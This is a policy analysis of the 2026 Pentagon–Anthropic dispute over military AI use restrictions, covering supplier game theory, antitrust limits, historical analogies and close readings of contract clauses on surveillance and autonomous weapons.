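| Nvidia | Announced 1 May | No supplier restrictions beyond US law |
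| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection | Announced 1 May | Lawful operational use; little else disclosed |
| Oracle | Announced 1 May | Lawful use; little else disclosed |

The announcement made the Department appear to have more alternatives than it did. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were still finalising details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were included largely for their cloud infrastructure. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a 6 July letter to Hegseth that Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not yet publicly released a model. OpenAI's tools were still not running on classified networks when the list came out.

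Warren asked for the full text of all eight contracts and asked whether the Department had offered any of the companies terms that it had refused Anthropic. Without the texts, outsiders can't rank the deals with confidence, because the accounts of Google's and Nvidia's terms come from leaks and unnamed sources, and OpenAI chose which passages of its contract to publish. Still, the reported order is suggestive, because Google and Nvidia, the two later signers whose terms leaked, both seem to have kept less control than OpenAI did.

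### How quickly the Department replaced Claude

On 27 February Hegseth allowed six months for the handover. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Smaller companies also benefited. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals were calling defence AI start-ups by April.

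On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The original target had been the end of August. The work on Maven, the targeting and intelligence platform that Palantir runs, had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quoted him saying it was a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. In early October the BBC reported that the Department had stopped using Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

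The switch took a little over seven months, during a war. That timing shows that Anthropic had real leverage but that such leverage runs out quickly.

The switch's effect on performance is harder to establish. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both had reasons to say so, because Michael had led the break with Anthropic and Palantir sells the platform. One official told Vincent anonymously that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the restricted setting, where staff could not build agents or connect the model to their inboxes, so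 the comparison is little evidence of which model is better.

Model quality still attracted some government demand. Breaking Defense reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities, despite the ban.

### A game with two suppliers

Several of these companies said they shared Anthropic's concerns. In late February, Altman told staff and the public that OpenAI had the same red lines (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026), and Google has said its own are much the same. A simple game shows how suppliers that all want a limit can still end up without it.

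Suppose two suppliers, A and B, each decide whether to hold out for a restriction or to yield. The payoffs are invented and combine profit with whatever value each supplier puts on the restriction. If both hold out, the government has to accept the restriction, and each supplier gets 4. If both yield, they share the business without the restriction, and each gets 3. A supplier that holds out alone gets 0, because it loses the sale and the government uses the other's model without the restriction. A supplier that yields alone gets *x*. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

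| | B holds out | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds out** | 4, 4 | 0, *x* |
| **A yields** | *x*, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose the lone yielder wins the whole market, so *x* is 6. If B holds out, A gets 6 by yielding and 4 by holding out. If B yields, A gets 3 by yielding and 0 by holding out. Yielding is a dominant strategy for A because it is better whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both yield and get 3, although each would have got 4 if both had held out.

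Now suppose *x* is 3.5, perhaps because a supplier that yields alone loses staff and customers. If B holds out, A gets 4 by holding out too and only 3.5 by yielding. The same is true for B, so joint refusal is now stable. But joint yielding is also stable, because a supplier that expects its rival to yield gets 3 by yielding and 0 by holding out.

Joint refusal is possible under these payoffs, but the outcome depends on what each supplier expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold out with probability *q*, holding out is worth 4*q* to A on average, and yielding is worth 3.5*q* + 3(1 − *q*). Holding out is better only when *q* is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent, so a little doubt about B is enough to make A yield. With three rivals, any one of which could supply the government alone, A would need to be about 95 per cent sure that each would hold out, if their decisions are independent.

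Retaliation also raises this threshold. If the government punishes a lone supplier for holding out, so that the supplier's payoff is −3 instead of 0, A needs to be about 92 per cent sure that B will hold out too, instead of 86 per cent.

Repeated bargaining makes it easier for suppliers to hold out together. In the version where yielding alone gives a supplier 6, suppose the suppliers meet again at every contract renewal and cooperation ends for good once one of them yields. A supplier that yields gets 6 now and 3 at each later renewal, while continued cooperation gives it 4 every time. It should hold out if it values each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before. That is plausible for a product that governments buy every year, but less so if the first supplier on a classified network expects to stay there for a decade.

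The game also assumes that both suppliers care about the restriction, but xAI gave no sign that it did. Such a supplier will yield regardless of what its rivals do, and once the government can rely on its model, the others are choosing between payoffs of 3 and 0. In February, it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude, so xAI's signature alone did not decide the outcome. The Department needed a second good model, and for a few days OpenAI's decision mattered a great deal.

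### What each supplier expected of the others

Google's rivals already had reason to doubt that it would keep its limits on AI use. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, the company let the contract lapse and adopted principles that ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025). It removed those pledges on 4 February 2025. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security (quoted in The Star, *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes*, 2025).

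Even if that argument is right, the change affected later bargaining, because a rival deciding a year later whether to hold out could no longer count on Google to refuse. Google had made its pledge alone and could withdraw it without anyone's agreement. It did keep some limits on its own conduct. In February 2026 it left a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. But declining a project does not restrict what the customer does with a model the company has already supplied.

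Staff at Google and OpenAI tried to restore trust between the suppliers. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing the Department's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. They accused the Department of dividing the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Nearly 900 people eventually signed, according to Fortune (2026).

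They were right if the payoffs resembled the version with 3.5, where knowing that a rival will refuse is a reason to refuse. In the version with 6, the same knowledge makes yielding most tempting, because the only supplier to yield takes everything. Public solidarity helps only if a supplier loses something by breaking it. Staff can impose some of that loss by leaving, as OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, did over the agreement. Staff pressure did not stop Google from making a deal in April, although one of its research scientists, Alex Turner, criticised the deal publicly.

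OpenAI asked the Department to offer every laboratory the same terms it offered OpenAI. It also asked officials to resolve their dispute with Anthropic and told them that the company should not be designated a supply chain risk. Equal terms reduce the reward for accepting fewer limits, since rivals can sign the same contract. They also make the buyer more reluctant to make concessions, because it must extend each one to every supplier. A weak first contract can also become the most that any supplier gets. Google's reported terms suggest that the Department did not treat OpenAI's as a minimum.

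Anthropic's refusal may have strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position, because the Department had already lost one supplier and had more reason to avoid losing another. Three days after the break with Anthropic, the Department agreed to wording in OpenAI's contract that covered commercially acquired data about Americans. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by thezvi, which relies partly on private sources, reports that the Department's insistence on analysing such data had been the final sticking point with Anthropic. Public criticism of the first version of OpenAI's contract probably mattered too, so it is unclear how much of the change came from Anthropic's departure.

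### What antitrust law lets suppliers agree

US antitrust law may prevent suppliers from agreeing to hold out together for limits on use. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include a joint refusal to sell to a customer. According to thezvi, OpenAI did not think it could lawfully even consult Anthropic about terms.

Serving the public interest is a weak antitrust defence for competitors who agree to limit competition. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together stopped accepting court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. The government was their customer, and they argued that better pay would give poor defendants better representation. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*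 (1978), the Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding among themselves because such bidding endangered public safety.

AI developers would have a somewhat better case. The lawyers wanted more money for themselves, whereas a shared ban on mass surveillance sets no price and might reduce its supporters' sales. A court might therefore weigh the ban's benefits to competition against its harms instead of condemning it automatically. But even under that test, mainly benefits to competition count, and protecting civil liberties is hard to present as one. No court has decided such a case about military AI, and few general counsels would want their company to be the first defendant.

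Each supplier may normally decide alone whom to sell to and on what terms. It may publish its usage policy, and a rival may read the policy and independently adopt the same one. Competitors may also lobby Congress together for a law that binds them all. This is the safest route to a common limit because the courts protect joint petitioning of the government.

Suppliers can usually work together lawfully on technical standards, such as a test of how reliably a model identifies civilians, if each remains free to sell to whomever it likes. Companies unsure about a plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among suppliers and gives participants a defence against antitrust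 claims. The government is unlikely to sponsor an agreement that imposes use restrictions if the administration opposes them.

### The drugs used in executions

Drug manufacturers have come closer than anyone to a general refusal, with no known agreement among them. Like AI developers, they sold a product with many ordinary uses, and the government wanted it for a lawful purpose that they rejected.

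For decades most US states that carried out lethal injections used three drugs. Sodium thiopental made the prisoner unconscious, a second drug caused paralysis, and potassium chloride stopped the heart. Hospira, the only US manufacturer of thiopental, planned to move production to Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted an assurance that the drug would not be used in executions. Hospira sold through distributors and could not promise where every vial would go, so in January 2011 it gave up making the drug.

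States turned to pentobarbital for executions, a sedative that the Danish company Lundbeck sold to treat severe epilepsy. Lundbeck asked the states to stop. When they did not, it had a single specialist pharmacy screen orders from July 2011 and refuse those from prisons in states that carried out executions. Buyers had to agree in writing not to resell the drug without permission. When Lundbeck sold the product to another company later that year, it required the new owner to keep these controls.

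European governments closed off other sources. Britain restricted exports of thiopental to the United States in November 2010. In December 2011 the European Union began requiring authorisation to export certain barbiturates that could be used in executions. An export control binds every supplier in its territory, so a company that complies need not worry that a competitor there will take the order.

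American manufacturers mostly acted one at a time. Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, announced in May 2016 that it would sell seven products only to selected wholesalers and other buyers that agreed not to resell them to prisons for executions. Government buyers had to certify that the drugs were for patients. By then, more than 20 companies had similar controls, and no manufacturer of federally approved drugs was openly supplying them for executions.

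The game explains why this refusal held. An execution uses a few vials of a drug, so a company that supplied them while the others refused would have earned almost nothing and attracted a lot of bad publicity. Its payoff would have been well below the payoff from refusing. Classified AI work is worth far more, and some customers and investors admire a company for taking it on.

Even so, prisons obtained some restricted drugs. In April 2017 Arkansas planned to execute eight men in 11 days, before its supply of the sedative midazolam expired. McKesson, a distributor, sued the state. It said that prison officials had used a doctor's medical licence to buy a paralytic made by Pfizer, had not disclosed the purpose, and had kept the drug after McKesson refunded the money. Two local judges blocked the paralytic's use, but the Arkansas Supreme Court set aside the first order and suspended the second.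 The state executed four of the men, and other litigation and a clemency recommendation stopped the remaining executions. In 2018 a Nevada judge halted an execution hours beforehand after the manufacturer Alvogen made a similar complaint.

Several states, including Texas, Missouri and Georgia, turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and whose products do not go through federal approval. Legislatures then passed laws that hide the suppliers' names. These laws protect pharmacies from protest, but they also stop a manufacturer from finding out whether someone has diverted its product.

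Other states changed the drug or the method. Some replaced stronger sedatives with midazolam. In 2014 Clayton Lockett died in Oklahoma 43 minutes after his execution began, and Joseph Wood took almost two hours to die in Arizona. Critics blamed midazolam, though Oklahoma's investigators put most of the blame in Lockett's case on a badly placed intravenous line. Tennessee brought back the electric chair as a fallback in 2014, and Utah did the same with the firing squad in 2015. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina executed a prisoner by firing squad in March 2025.

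The number of executions in the United States fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016 and 11 in 2021. The drug companies' restrictions cannot explain the whole decline, which began long before them. There were 98 executions in 1999, so more than half of the decline from then to 2016 came before Hospira left the market. New death sentences also fell, from over 300 a year in the mid-1990s to about 30 in 2016, and a drug shortage cannot explain that drop. Courts and governors halted some executions for other reasons, and the pandemic delayed many in 2020 and 2021. In 2025 the total rose to 47, the highest since 2009, with the manufacturers' restrictions still in place.

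The effect is clearer in individual states. South Carolina executed nobody between 2011 and 2024, and its officials blamed the lack of drugs. The state obtained pentobarbital within months of passing a secrecy law in 2023 and resumed executions the next year. In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine postponed executions partly because he feared that manufacturers would stop selling drugs to the state for its hospitals and other public services. Those companies had leverage because the state needed their other products and could not easily replace them.

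The manufacturers made it much harder for prisons to obtain their products, which was most of what they could control. They delayed some executions, perhaps for years, and changed how states carried out others. An AI developer that refuses alone should expect a similar result on a shorter timescale. The Department found another AI supplier in seven months, while South Carolina took about 12 years to find another supply of execution drugs.

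## Choosing the prohibited uses and wording the clause

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States agreed to sell the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised Canada to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and it made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water. The reactor, later called CIRUS, started up in 1960. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

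The description was more plausible then than it sounds now. The United States had its own programme to use nuclear explosives to dig harbours and release natural gas, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised its members a share in the benefits of peaceful explosions. In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had written to Indira Gandhi that Canada would reassess its cooperation if India used Canadian supplies to develop a nuclear explosive. Gandhi declined to interpret the agreement for a hypothetical case. Trudeau's letter put Canada's reading on record, but 15 years after the agreement was signed, he could not make India accept that reading.

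Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test and ended it in 1976, after talks on stricter terms failed. From December 1974 it required its customers to promise not to use Canadian supplies in any nuclear explosive device, whatever the stated purpose. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting states formed in response to the test, adopted the same approach. Under its 1978 guidelines, members should supply listed items only after a government gives formal assurances "explicitly excluding uses which would result in any nuclear explosive device".

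In the same year, the US Congress rewrote section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which sets the terms of civil nuclear agreements. A partner country must now guarantee, subject to inspections, that it will not use US supplies, or nuclear material made with them, for an explosive device, for research on one, or for any other military purpose. It needs US consent to reprocess spent fuel or pass supplies to a third country. If a partner that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state tests a device, the United States can demand its equipment and material back.

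The new texts prohibited nuclear explosive devices themselves instead of defining the prohibited use by its purpose. Two governments can hardly dispute whether a device exploded, even if they disagree about whether the explosion was peaceful. The drafters accepted that this wording would also prohibit harmless uses, such as digging a canal with nuclear explosives. The new wording could not fix the old agreement, however, and India ran CIRUS until 2010 without accepting the new terms for it.

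An AI developer choosing what to prohibit faces the same choice between naming purposes and naming conduct. Like "peaceful purposes", "mass surveillance" is a phrase that nearly everyone agrees on, but people disagree about what it covers. "Ranking residents by where their phones have been" describes a specific act that an official either did or did not do. The developer must also decide whether to prohibit conduct that the law allows. A ban that only repeats the law gives the developer a right to complain about unlawful conduct but no protection against lawful conduct that it fears.

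### Anthropic's two prohibitions

The full text of Anthropic's military usage policy is not public, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that it always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Several of these words need definitions. "Mass" needs a number or some other test. "Americans" could mean only citizens, whereas intelligence law protects "US persons", who include permanent residents and American companies. "Surveillance" could mean only gathering information, or it could also include analysing information that somebody else gathered.

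Intelligence agencies have exploited this last ambiguity before. According to Astral Codex Ten, officials use "gathering" for filling a database and reserve "collecting" for searching it. In 2013 the National Security Agency was collecting data on millions of Americans, in the ordinary sense of the word, but the director of national intelligence told the Senate under oath that it did not collect any type of data on them, adding "not wittingly".

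The weapons prohibition is just as open to interpretation. thezvi described it as a ban on autonomous weapons without a human in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. But a soldier who launches a drone is in that chain, even if the drone then chooses its own targets. A definition would have to specify which step requires a human decision.

The Department's proposed replacement was even looser. In a version that Emil Michael made public, the Department would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and keep the ability to override or disable the system, "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought the last two words would let the Department avoid the commitment. Officials could decide, perhaps sensibly, that an override was inappropriate because an enemy could hijack it, and the promise would then require nothing. thezvi reports that the Department eventually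 offered to drop most uses of the phrase. Anthropic offered to allow some work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on intelligence wiretaps, so both sides were still making concessions when the talks broke down.

### OpenAI's text of 28 February

OpenAI published the main passages of its contract alongside a summary of its principles. The summary lists unconditional bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but the contract attaches a condition to each ban.

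The contract first lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". The second phrase adds little, because a lawful purpose is already consistent with the law. The same sentence refers to "operational requirements", which the Department sets itself, and to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", without naming those protocols.

The Department may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The word "independently" exempts any arrangement in which a person plays some part, perhaps only by pressing a button to confirm the model's choice. The condition exempts more, because the ban applies only where another rule already requires human control. US policy does require a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. For most other weapons,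 the main rule is the Department's own directive, which refers to human judgment instead of control and permits weapons that choose their own targets. The clause on other high-stakes decisions has the same structure and the same weakness.

On intelligence, the contract lists laws that the Department must obey when it handles private information, along with directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, but hardly any government programme is literally unconstrained. A programme that read every American's messages would have a constraint if it deleted them after five years or logged each search. An agency could also argue that data anyone can buy is not private.

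The contract also excludes domestic law enforcement, "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act" and other law. The act, passed in 1878, restricts the use of federal troops as police except where Congress has authorised it, as it has for insurrections. The exclusion again adds no restriction beyond existing law.

Such clauses still have some value because they make an unlawful use a breach of contract as well, and OpenAI has noted that it could terminate the agreement over a breach. But Anthropic was concerned about surveillance that the law allows, and the February text offered very little protection against that.

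### The addition of 2 March

The first of the two added sentences provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons or nationals. In the second, the Department "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberately tracking, surveilling or monitoring them, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

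The word "intentionally" excludes accidents from the prohibition. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to map a foreign propaganda network, and the agent also builds files on the Americans who replied to its posts. Nobody intended to watch them, so the Department has probably kept its promise. Anthropic had warned of this risk. Intention is also harder to prove than recklessness or negligence, as a law firm's chief executive pointed out in comments that thezvi collected. A supplier could narrow the gap by requiring the Department to delete any data it discovers it has collected by accident.

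"Consistent with applicable laws" may merely explain why the parties agreed to the ban, or it may limit the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids, in which case the ban again adds nothing. The first reading is better, because the law generally lets agencies buy and analyse commercial data. If the ban covered only unlawful surveillance, the words about commercial data would prohibit almost nothing, and courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a contract without effect.

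Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, described how a hostile government lawyer might still get around the clause. The lawyer would argue that "surveillance" has the same narrow meaning as in FISA, which concerns intercepting communications, so analysing purchased records doesn't count. The lawyer would also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply continuing activity aimed at a particular target, so a single search for everyone who went to a certain mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York would be neither. The first argument looks weak, because FISA defines "electronic surveillance" and the contract says only "surveillance", but the argument about single searches is more dangerous. Carson still thought that the new language went beyond current law and would be an improvement if the Department applied it in good faith.

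Carson also wondered whether "the Department understands" was weaker than "this limitation prohibits". It may be, but it puts the customer's own interpretation in writing at the time of the agreement, which Trudeau tried and failed to get from Gandhi.

According to OpenAI, the Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This promise is not in the sentences OpenAI quoted. The addition does not mention weapons.

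According to Axios, Google's contract states a shared view that the system should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. "Should not" usually expresses an expectation, whereas "shall not" or "will not" would create a duty. The reported wording also leaves open whether the phrase about oversight applies only to weapons. If it applies to both uses, mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight would be acceptable. Google also has no veto, which makes the shared view harder to read as a binding limit.

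### What Directive 3000.09 requires

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on a Department of Defense policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets once activated, from semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a type of tank does not.

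The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request instructions. It must also pass realistic tests against an enemy that adapts. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use.

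Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed drones or software that is not a weapon system at all.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Department for leaving "appropriate" as unclear as it was in the 2012 version. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats have defended the vagueness as deliberate, saying that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. They have a point, because a ship under missile attack cannot wait for an officer to approve each interception. But a supplier that borrows the phrase for its contract lets the customer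 decide what is appropriate.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. That may be the Department's practice, but the directive's text sets out how to get approval for a weapon that attacks without further human input.

The text may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, although it could have finished one without releasing it. DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023) described a provision in the fiscal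 2024 defence bill that requires the Department to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change.

Members of Congress have tried to influence the revision. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate's version would forbid planning attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgment, NOTUS reported, but it does not define that phrase either.

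### Does OpenAI's contract fix the rules?

A yearly review matters a great deal when a contract refers to "Department policy". OpenAI maintains that its agreement refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen the agreement's limits. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships likewise said the company intended "lawful" to mean lawful at the time of signing.

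The published text supports the claim at only one point, where it cites Directive 3000.09 with the date of 25 January 2023, and thezvi accepted that this might lock in that version of the directive. But the sentence containing the date requires verification and trials before AI goes into a weapon, and does not mention human judgment. The earlier sentence, which sets out when a human must be in control, refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date.

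The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" also don't fix a version of either law, because they are part of the names of laws that Congress has amended many times since. A lawyer for the Department could use the one reference that does fix a version against OpenAI, by arguing that it shows the drafters knew how to do so when they wanted to. Astral Codex Ten and the national security lawyer it consulted called OpenAI's interpretation highly non-standard. They added that the permission for "all lawful purposes" comes first and that later clauses do not automatically override it.

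OpenAI can reply that a court may consider what both parties meant, and that the company's public statements from the week of signing are evidence of this. But those statements are evidence only of what OpenAI meant, and they would count for more if the Department had said the same.

Fixing the rules as they stand at signing would still leave much open, because the 2023 directive already allows autonomous weapons and waivers. If the parties still want to fix them, a single sentence can require the Department to follow the rules in force at signing or those in force at the time of use, whichever restrict it more. That wording keeps the benefit of any stricter law Congress passes later. The supplier should attach copies of the rules, because the Department can replace a directive on its website.

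### A list of likely protesters

Two cases show how much the texts differ. In the first, a military command that expects demonstrations outside a base buys a month of phone location data covering 500,000 residents of a nearby city. It then asks a model to rank the residents by how likely they are to attend, based on their visits to earlier protests, union halls and places of worship.

The law alone leaves the answer uncertain. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Government agencies have argued that the ruling does not cover data they buy. The Privacy Act of 1974 is a bigger obstacle because it bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it has exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement. A supplier that agreed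 to all lawful uses would depend on a court to apply the act and reject the exceptions.

Anthropic's prohibition covers the list under any ordinary meaning of "mass surveillance", and Amodei had publicly given purchased movement records as his main example. This would be harder to argue if the command ranked only the 300 members of one organisation.

Under OpenAI's February text, the Department could defend the list if the list was lawful. It would say that the data was openly sold and that the command had limited the search to one city and one month. OpenAI's best reply would be that a protest has no foreign intelligence purpose, but that requirement applies to intelligence activities, and the command would call the search base security. On its most natural reading, the March addition forbids the list because the ranking is deliberate, concerns US persons and uses commercial data. The remaining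 risk is Carson's argument that one search is not monitoring. Google's text expresses disapproval but gives Google no clear way to act on it.

### A drone with a general order

In the second case, a commander orders a group of drones to destroy any armoured vehicle inside a square ten kilometres on each side during the next two hours. A model picks out vehicles in the drones' video and sends a drone at each one, without anyone approving the individual strikes.

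Something close to this has reportedly happened. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) described ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier. According to the drones' maker, the operators chose an area and AI identified the targets inside it.

Under Directive 3000.09 the system is autonomous, because "armoured vehicle" is a class of target. It could go into service only with senior approval or a waiver. The Department could argue that the commander had exercised appropriate judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. With a slightly different order, even the classification is doubtful. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent after one formation of tanks that scouts had seen 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones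 could hunt them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare seems to cover the drones, unless the commander counts as the human in the kill chain. OpenAI's February text probably permits them once the Department has approved the weapon, because no rule then requires human control. The March text does not apply. Google would have to argue that a general order is not appropriate oversight, and the Department would decide whether it is.

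OpenAI also relied on cloud-only deployment as a safeguard against fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such a weapon needs a model running on the weapon itself, and its contract allows models only in the cloud. But as Astral Codex Ten objected, a model in a data centre can steer a drone over a radio link, just as a distant human pilot does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argued, from the military side, that software which assigns targets to many drones is itself the weapon system, because the decision to strike is made there. The cloud restriction is a practical obstacle for only some missions, mainly those facing heavy electronic warfare, where jamming can cut the link.

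| Text | Ranking likely protesters | Drones under a general order |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use, with no other limit | Depends on the Privacy Act and unsettled case law | Allowed after approval or a waiver |
| Anthropic's prohibitions | Forbidden, though "mass" is undefined | Forbidden, unless the commander counts as the human in the chain |
| OpenAI, 28 February | Probably allowed if lawful | Probably allowed after approval |
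| OpenAI, with the 2 March addition | Probably forbidden; single searches are a risk | Unchanged |
| Google, as reported | Discouraged | Discouraged, unless the Department considers oversight appropriate |

### Writing a tighter clause

A supplier that wanted a clear answer in both cases could describe the conduct. For the first, it might write:

> The Department will not use the model to score, rank or search for people in the United States by their movements, associations or political activity, unless a court has approved the search of each person.

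And for the second:

> The Department will not let the model choose a person or a crewed vehicle to attack unless a human operator has first approved that particular target.

Neither clause uses the words "mass", "surveillance", "autonomous" or "appropriate". The first covers a single search as well as continuous monitoring, and protects foreign students as well as citizens. The second allows a ship to shoot down missiles and drones automatically. Similarly, the directive is more lenient about defence against equipment than about attacks on people.

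Under the first clause, the Department would have to go to court before using phone data to find people stranded by a hurricane or to work out whom a suspected spy had met. The supplier could limit the ban to searches of more than 1,000 people, but an agency could then cover a city of 500,000 by running 500 searches of 1,000 residents each. A limit on size therefore has to count all related searches over a period, such as a year. Each such rule makes the clause longer and easier for a lawyer to attack, so the drafters have to accept a clause that bans somewhat too much or too little.

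The clause should define "use" to include the use of the model's output, because a command could otherwise have the model write a ranking program and then run the program without it. Canada dealt with the equivalent problem in 1956, when it covered the reactor's products as well as the reactor. "The Department" should include its contractors and any agency it gives the model to. The prohibitions should also state that they override any general permission for lawful uses. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks believed that a supplier under an all-lawful-uses clause could not deliberately build filters to refuse lawful requests. An express prohibition removes the doubt about filters for the prohibited uses, whether or not that belief was right.

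### Exceptions

Officials are more likely to ignore a ban with no exceptions, or to reject it in advance, because unforeseen emergencies will arise. The hard part is deciding who grants the exceptions. In Michael's disputed account, the Department would have had to call Anthropic to get one, which an absolute ban would not have required. Offering exceptions on those terms gave the Department its best argument that Anthropic wanted a veto.

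The government's own rules contain a better model in NSPM-11, which lets an agency head keep an otherwise barred AI supplier for up to a year. The agency head must report the exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days and cannot delegate the report. A use restriction could include a similar exception. The secretary or deputy secretary could suspend the restriction for 30 days by signing a statement of the reason, so no officer would need to phone the supplier during a battle. Whoever signed the statement would have to notify the supplier and the congressional defence committees within a week.

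Letting the customer suspend a restriction weakens its promise, and having to sign for the suspension would not stop an official determined to misuse the model. It could still deter the many abuses that depend on nobody senior having to take responsibility, because a named official who must sign and explain has a reason to hesitate, and leaves a record if he goes ahead. The supplier can reduce the risk further by capping the number of suspensions in a year and by allowing none for the surveillance ban, since few emergencies require a list of half a million residents within the hour. For secret operations, the notice would have to leave out the details. Under a similar measure for waivers of Directive 3000.09, summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Department would notify Congress within 30 days, giving the reason and the expected duration, with a classified annex if necessary.

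The parties can agree on some exceptions in advance. They could list defence against incoming missiles, searches for missing soldiers and disaster relief as permitted uses, which would leave fewer reasons for an emergency suspension.

### Expiry and review

Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that an AI policy can be outdated after six months. The Department also wants new models within 30 days of release, so a clause that names one model version may lapse almost at once. The contract should apply to every model the supplier delivers under it, and its restrictions on existing data or output should continue after it ends. Under Section 123, the guarantee of safeguards on nuclear supplies similarly lasts as long as the partner holds the material, even if the rest of the agreement has expired.

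The limit on weapons needs a way to end, because it is justified partly by the unreliability of current models. A test agreed in advance is fairer than a promise to reconsider. Suppose human crews attack the wrong target in 1 of every 200 engagements, and the parties agree to lift the accuracy part of the restriction once a model does better. If the model makes no such mistake in 600 realistic trials, they can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below the human one.

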